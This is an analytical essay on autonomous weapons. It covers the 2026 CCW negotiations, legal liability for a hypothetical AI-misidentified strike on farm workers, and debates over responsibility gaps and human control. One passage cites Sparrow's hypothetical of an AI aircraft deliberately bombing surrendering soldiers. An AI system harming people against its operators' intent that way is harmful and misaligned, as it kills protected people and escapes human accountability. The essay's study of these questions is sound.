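A rule could link human control to reliability through the limits that planners set. Suppose a force accepts at most one wrong attack in 20. The farmland software met that standard only when planners limited the area, the hour and the target class. If it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless vehicles instead of 5 percent, and still recognised 90 percent of launchers, it would meet the standard without the narrower class, with about one attack in 90 hitting a harmless vehicle. Without the curfew, about one in 19 would, which is slightly too many. Under this rule, less reliable software would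 need tighter human limits, even though nobody could intervene during the attack.

### The November conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A majority there backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

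*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks in detail, from the viewpoint of someone who wants a treaty. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

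The expert group has a mandate to draft a text in 2027 and 2028, Jurist reports. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group has a deadline and something to draft, but any party can still stop the result from becoming law.

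Estimates of support for a treaty depend on what is counted. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's total halfway through the conference. Jurist describes these 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports the campaign's wider count of 130 countries, which must include some outside the CCW because the convention has fewer parties than that. The campaign says only about a dozen states are opposed, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

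At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said he saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but said its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". At the November conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist. That preference fits its earlier reliance on existing law.

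Some states that joined the September consensus also read the report narrowly. Türkiye stated for the record that references to human judgment and control create no new legal standards and don't require "constant direct human control". It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

### A treaty or existing law?

Opponents of a treaty can point out that the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, whether a pilot or a computer picks the target. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons before using them. Russia adds that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, which is plausible where the alternative is inaccurate artillery. Sari warns that rules based on today's division of work between people and machines will quickly become outdated.

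National reviews can deal with details that a treaty can't, such as the false-alarm rate of one drone in one kind of terrain, but outsiders seldom see the results. A review might find a drone lawful in open country, but an enemy or an ally wouldn't know what area or error rate the reviewers had assumed. Türkiye and the United States haven't joined Additional Protocol I, and Türkiye insists in its statement that each state carry out reviews according to its own obligations.

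Supporters of a treaty want clearer and more uniform rules. Austria told the September meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. The ICRC worries that weapons designed to attack people will spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. A binding rule would be harder to abandon than a national policy, and a government might more readily accept limits on its own weapons if its rivals had to accept them too.

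The case for a treaty is strongest for specific prohibitions, such as the ICRC's proposed limits on what an autonomous weapon may target. If a treaty limited target types, a list like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drones' code could be evidence of a violation even if nobody could prove what the operators intended. Enforcement would still be difficult, because an army can encrypt its code or add a new target type with a software update. A treaty that only repeated "context-appropriate human judgement and control" would achieve much less, because states already interpret those words differently.

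Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Those states could then write a treaty without Russian or American consent, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, but it wouldn't bind countries that refused to join. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises the focus on a treaty as the only question. Governments can restrict their own forces in the meantime, as Ukraine reportedly has for attacks on people.

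## Who answers when a strike goes wrong

When a strike kills the wrong people, a rule requiring human judgment at least gives investigators someone to question, though that person may have had little to do with the mistake. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software proposed with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander authorises the strike, and it goes as planned.

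Suppose software marks a lorry at the edge of a village as a missile launcher, again with a score of 0.94. An operator passes the recommendation on to a commander, who has 30 seconds to review it. She approves the strike, and a missile kills nine farm workers on the back of the lorry. The operator, the commander, the testers, the developer and the state might each have to answer for the deaths, but the law applies a different test to each.

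### The operator and the commander

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, the operator generally committed a war crime only if he acted with intent and knowledge. Prosecutors would have to prove that he meant to direct an attack at civilians. If he honestly believed the lorry was a launcher, he would normally not be guilty, even if he formed that belief carelessly. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. National military law can also punish simple negligence.

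The best evidence would be a recording of his screen. Footage of people climbing onto the lorry would count heavily against him. If the screen showed only a blurred shape and a score, prosecutors would need other evidence, such as proof that he knew most of that morning's flags had been wrong.

The commander ordered the strike, so she could be guilty of the same crime on the same kind of proof. The law of war judges her by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. She must take every feasible step to verify the target, and Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, explains that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. He argues that a force can't rely on an autonomous weapon alone if it could feasibly use another sensor that would measurably improve identification. The same reasoning applies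 to a commander who relies on targeting software.

The reason she had only 30 seconds therefore matters. If the launcher seemed about to fire at a city, she may have had no more time. If her headquarters allotted 30 seconds to every target to get through a list, she could have waited for a drone to look at the lorry, and whoever set the limit shares the fault. Investigators would need the order that set the limit and a record of which drones were free. Failing to take a feasible precaution violates the law of war, but it is not by itself a crime under the Rome Statute.

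Her superiors could be liable under command responsibility, which applies to commanders who knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But if the operator and the commander both made honest mistakes, no subordinate committed a crime. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want courts to close this gap by recognising AI systems as "digital subordinates". That would usefully focus courts on whether officers knew how the software failed and whether they acted on it. But software has no intent, so judges would have to decide when a wrong output counts as a crime. Governments could reach the same result more directly by making it an offence to field software recklessly.

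### The testers and the developer

Schmitt points out that the legal review of a new weapon covers its intended use, not a particular attack. Testers could therefore be held responsible for approving software that couldn't tell launchers from lorries, but not for a commander's decision to use it in a setting they had ruled out. Poor testing is not in itself an international crime, so the usual penalties would be disciplinary.

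Investigators would check whether conditions on the day matched the test conditions, and whether the software that marked the lorry was the version that had passed the tests. According to The Cove, scholars are still debating whether decision-support software needs a new legal review after an update or retraining. Without a new review, the testers might truthfully say they had never seen the version that proposed this target.

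Whether the developer is liable depends on product-liability law. In most American states, people injured by a defective product can sue its maker, often without proving negligence, although courts have not always treated software as a product. Military suppliers have an extra defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the defence's three conditions in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026): the government must have approved precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government about the dangers involved.

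The *Hencely* case arose from a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber, a Taliban operative, worked for the contractor Fluor, and the Army found Fluor's lax supervision primarily responsible. An injured soldier sued Fluor. Lower courts dismissed the case because it arose from wartime combat activities, but the Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three, holding that this does not protect contractors from being sued over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised.

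If the Pentagon had chosen the score at which the software marks a launcher, and the developer had warned how many lorries this would include, the developer would have a strong defence. If the contract did not address the fault, or if the force bought a standard commercial model, *Boyle* would generally not help the developer. The main evidence would be the contract, the warnings and the developer's own test results. The farm workers' families would still face a harder case than the soldier in *Hencely*, because the military itself ordered the strike that killed their relatives, and the Supreme Court left room to bar suits over conduct that is fairly the military's own.

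### The state

In theory, the state is the easiest to hold responsible. International law treats its armed forces' actions as its own, even when they exceed their orders, and nobody has to prove which officer was at fault. The families' government would have to show whose missile it was, which fragments might establish, and that the attack broke the law of war. The violation is harder to prove because the attacking state holds the target file, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake about a target violates the rule of distinction.

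Few courts could hear the claim. International courts usually need both states' consent, and the United States keeps its immunity from claims over its forces' combat in wartime. Governments sometimes pay anyway. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the United States agreed to compensate the Iranian victims' families without admitting liability.

Changing one fact in the hypothetical can change who answers:

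| What the records show | Who would mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The commander saw farm workers on the lorry and approved the strike anyway | The commander, for a war crime |
| A drone could have checked the lorry within minutes | The state, and whoever set the 30-second limit, through military discipline |
| Testers hid a high error rate on farm vehicles | The testers, through military discipline or national criminal law |
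| The developer knew of the fault and didn't warn the military | The developer, if a court lets the families sue |
| Everyone acted reasonably and the software was wrong | Possibly the state, but probably no individual |

### The responsibility gap

If everyone acted reasonably, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible because no one had enough control or knowledge. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that the user of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and so can control it and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour. One of his examples is a robot dog that learns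 that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child.

Matthias also considers software that diagnoses lung cancer. It was meant for places that have no expert who could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. The commander, who has only 30 seconds, faces a similar difficulty. If she had time to identify every vehicle properly, her force would have much less need for the software.

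Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war by imagining an aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers are not to blame if they took care and disclosed the risk. The commander accepted a risk, as an artillery officer does, but blaming the commander becomes less fair the more the machine chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear responsibility.

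He argues that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, because otherwise "we treat our enemy like vermin". He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. In his view, human approval doesn't fully solve the problem, because a pilot who fires at an icon on a screen still depends on the AI that labelled it.

Schmitt replies that people can be responsible for an attack without controlling it, because someone programmed the weapon and someone decided to use it. For example, an operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters into an area where they mix. Any commander who ordered the attack, or knew it was coming and didn't stop it, is also criminally responsible.

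Schmitt is right about such cases, but in all of them somebody knew of the danger or should have known. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that this approach works badly for a jammed drone, because nobody can verify what its sensors detected, even after the strike. Schmitt's examples also don't cover a well-tested system that fails in a way no reasonable person foresaw.

Sparrow's argument, however, assumes a machine far more independent than image-recognition software. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his time resembled artillery. A classifier with a known error rate is similar, because an officer can allow for its errors much as a gunner does for the scatter of shells. With such software, the usual obstacle to accountability is probably missing evidence or unwillingness to investigate. Software that devises its own plans or keeps learning during a war would come closer to Sparrow's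 example.

A known error rate also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Suppose 95 percent of the software's calls are right and its errors are independent. A commander who approves 60 of them without catching any errors has a 95 percent chance of approving at least one wrong strike, even though each approval looked reasonable. Prosecutors look for intent in a particular attack and may find none in any of the 60. But whoever accepted a 5 percent error rate for the whole campaign knew that some strikes would almost certainly be wrong, so that person bears more responsibility than the commander who had 30 seconds to decide on each strike.

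In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. This would guarantee that somebody has to explain the deaths and perhaps resign. But a court couldn't fairly imprison a minister for an unforeseeable error just because the minister had volunteered, so the idea works better for political responsibility than for criminal guilt.

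### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that the wrong person is held responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure largely beyond their control, which protects the technology.

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. Operators had shut off emergency pumps, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the indirect one misled them. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking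 was off while Uber's software was driving.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see the fault, and that months of inquiries had implicated the manufacturer by the time the story became public. The commander in the hypothetical would be in a worse position, because the deaths would probably make the news within hours and the log would record that she had clicked "approve".

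But armed forces seem less inclined than the press to blame the operator. American investigators found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedures, and the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew of the Vincennes. For the farm workers' families, the greater risk may be that no one is held accountable.

### Moving responsibility to earlier decisions

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that a late human override is least dependable in combat, where people most want one. Operators in traffic management can see an error and correct it, but operators in combat have little time, may know no more than the machine, and can't undo a strike.

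Santoro gives the example of intelligence that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers who see a white van have to judge from its movements and timing whether it is the right one. He reasons that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, a tired soldier with seconds to decide may do no better.

Santoro wants senior people to set the balance between missed threats and dead civilians in advance, through doctrine and law, so that it doesn't vary with each operator's nerves. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing individual targets.

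The people who made the earlier decisions would then be accountable. Military law already distinguishes an honest mistake from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. Santoro would apply the same distinctions to an engineer who ignored a known fault or a procurement officer who skipped the checks.

His argument is convincing when the commander sees only what the software saw, but weaker when an independent check is easy. No one could have expected a software designer to know about the school playground in Minab. Spreading responsibility along the chain also risks letting each person blame somebody else. A force can reduce that risk by naming one person who answers for each decision, including what score counts as a target and how much time is allowed for review.

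### Records that make accountability possible

The Cove suggests several procedures units could try. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item. Staff would flag targets that came from suspect data or a recently updated model. A second officer would have to approve strikes above a set level of risk. The legal officer would ask five questions, the first being whether the unit can verify the target independently of the AI and the last being what the commander would ask if given ten more seconds.

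These are good questions, but they take time. Reading out four items could use up ten of the commander's 30 seconds, and nobody could answer five legal questions in the other 20. Staff would have to do most of this work before the target reached her. If nobody was in immediate danger, it would be better to drop the deadline.

A log that records only clicks can't show why a commander approved a strike. A useful log would also save what was on the screen, which version of the model was running and a sentence giving the commander's reason. Investigators could check a reason like "drone saw raised launch tube at 14:10" against the video, while "score of 0.94" would show that she relied on the software alone. The log should also include rejected targets, so that investigators can see whether an approver ever said no.

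Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for audits, reporting and reviews after military action. Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigations of incidents, modelled on those in aviation. Aviation investigators mainly try to establish causes rather than guilt, which makes people more willing to admit mistakes. Armed forces could likewise protect statements to a safety inquiry while giving criminal investigators full access to the logs.

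### If machines become more reliable than people

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain. It doesn't act out of fear or anger, and engineers could design it to avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled the Vincennes crew.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban fighting. In their favour, machines can train in many more situations than soldiers can, and no exercise can give soldiers a realistic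 fear of death. The law also relies largely on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands, which software could learn to recognise. Heller accepts that some cases, such as two boys playing with toy guns, still need human judgment.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects this comparison between people and machines. She stresses how hard it is to hold anyone criminally responsible for a machine's mistake when no person had the necessary intent or knowledge. Heller also quotes her objection that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, which is a serious problem for his test.

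Little evidence so far supports the benefits Arkin expects. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase may have had other causes, and today's software is much better. But a government that promises fewer civilian deaths should have to support that promise with figures.

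Some objections to autonomous weapons would apply even if the weapons never misidentified anyone. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow argues that they fail to show enemy combatants the respect they deserve as people. A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons are no different in this way from weapons that armies already accept. Artillery shells, for example, also have no ability to recognize the worth of the people they hit.

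The commander in the hypothetical didn't consider the farm workers because she didn't know they were there. If dignity requires someone to think about each person before killing them, her 30-second approval fails too, and so does much modern bombing. But if dignity requires someone to take responsibility and give the families an honest explanation, an officer who set an autonomous weapon's limits could do that.

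Requiring a human decision could also lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose machines killed five civilians in every 100 attacks and people killed eight. The requirement would then result in three more deaths per 100 attacks, and anyone who defends it on grounds of dignity has to explain why dignity justifies those deaths.

A related objection is that machines are not moral agents. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that moral reasoning doesn't reduce to rules and that machines can't act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's responsibility gap. One reply is that the law of war doesn't require good motives, so a soldier who spares a prisoner only out of fear of a court martial has still obeyed it.

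But people can also refuse to kill. Heller doubts that war becomes more humane when soldiers spare lawful targets, partly because their compassion is mixed with bias. Refusing an unlawful order is different, because a government that wants to massacre civilians needs many people to take part, and some of them may refuse or later testify. Machines that carry out any order would remove that obstacle, and greater accuracy would make them more effective at killing civilians. This is the best reason to keep people involved in decisions about force even if machines make fewer mistakes. It requires several people with the knowledge and authority to stop an operation, and an officer with 30 seconds per target lacks both.
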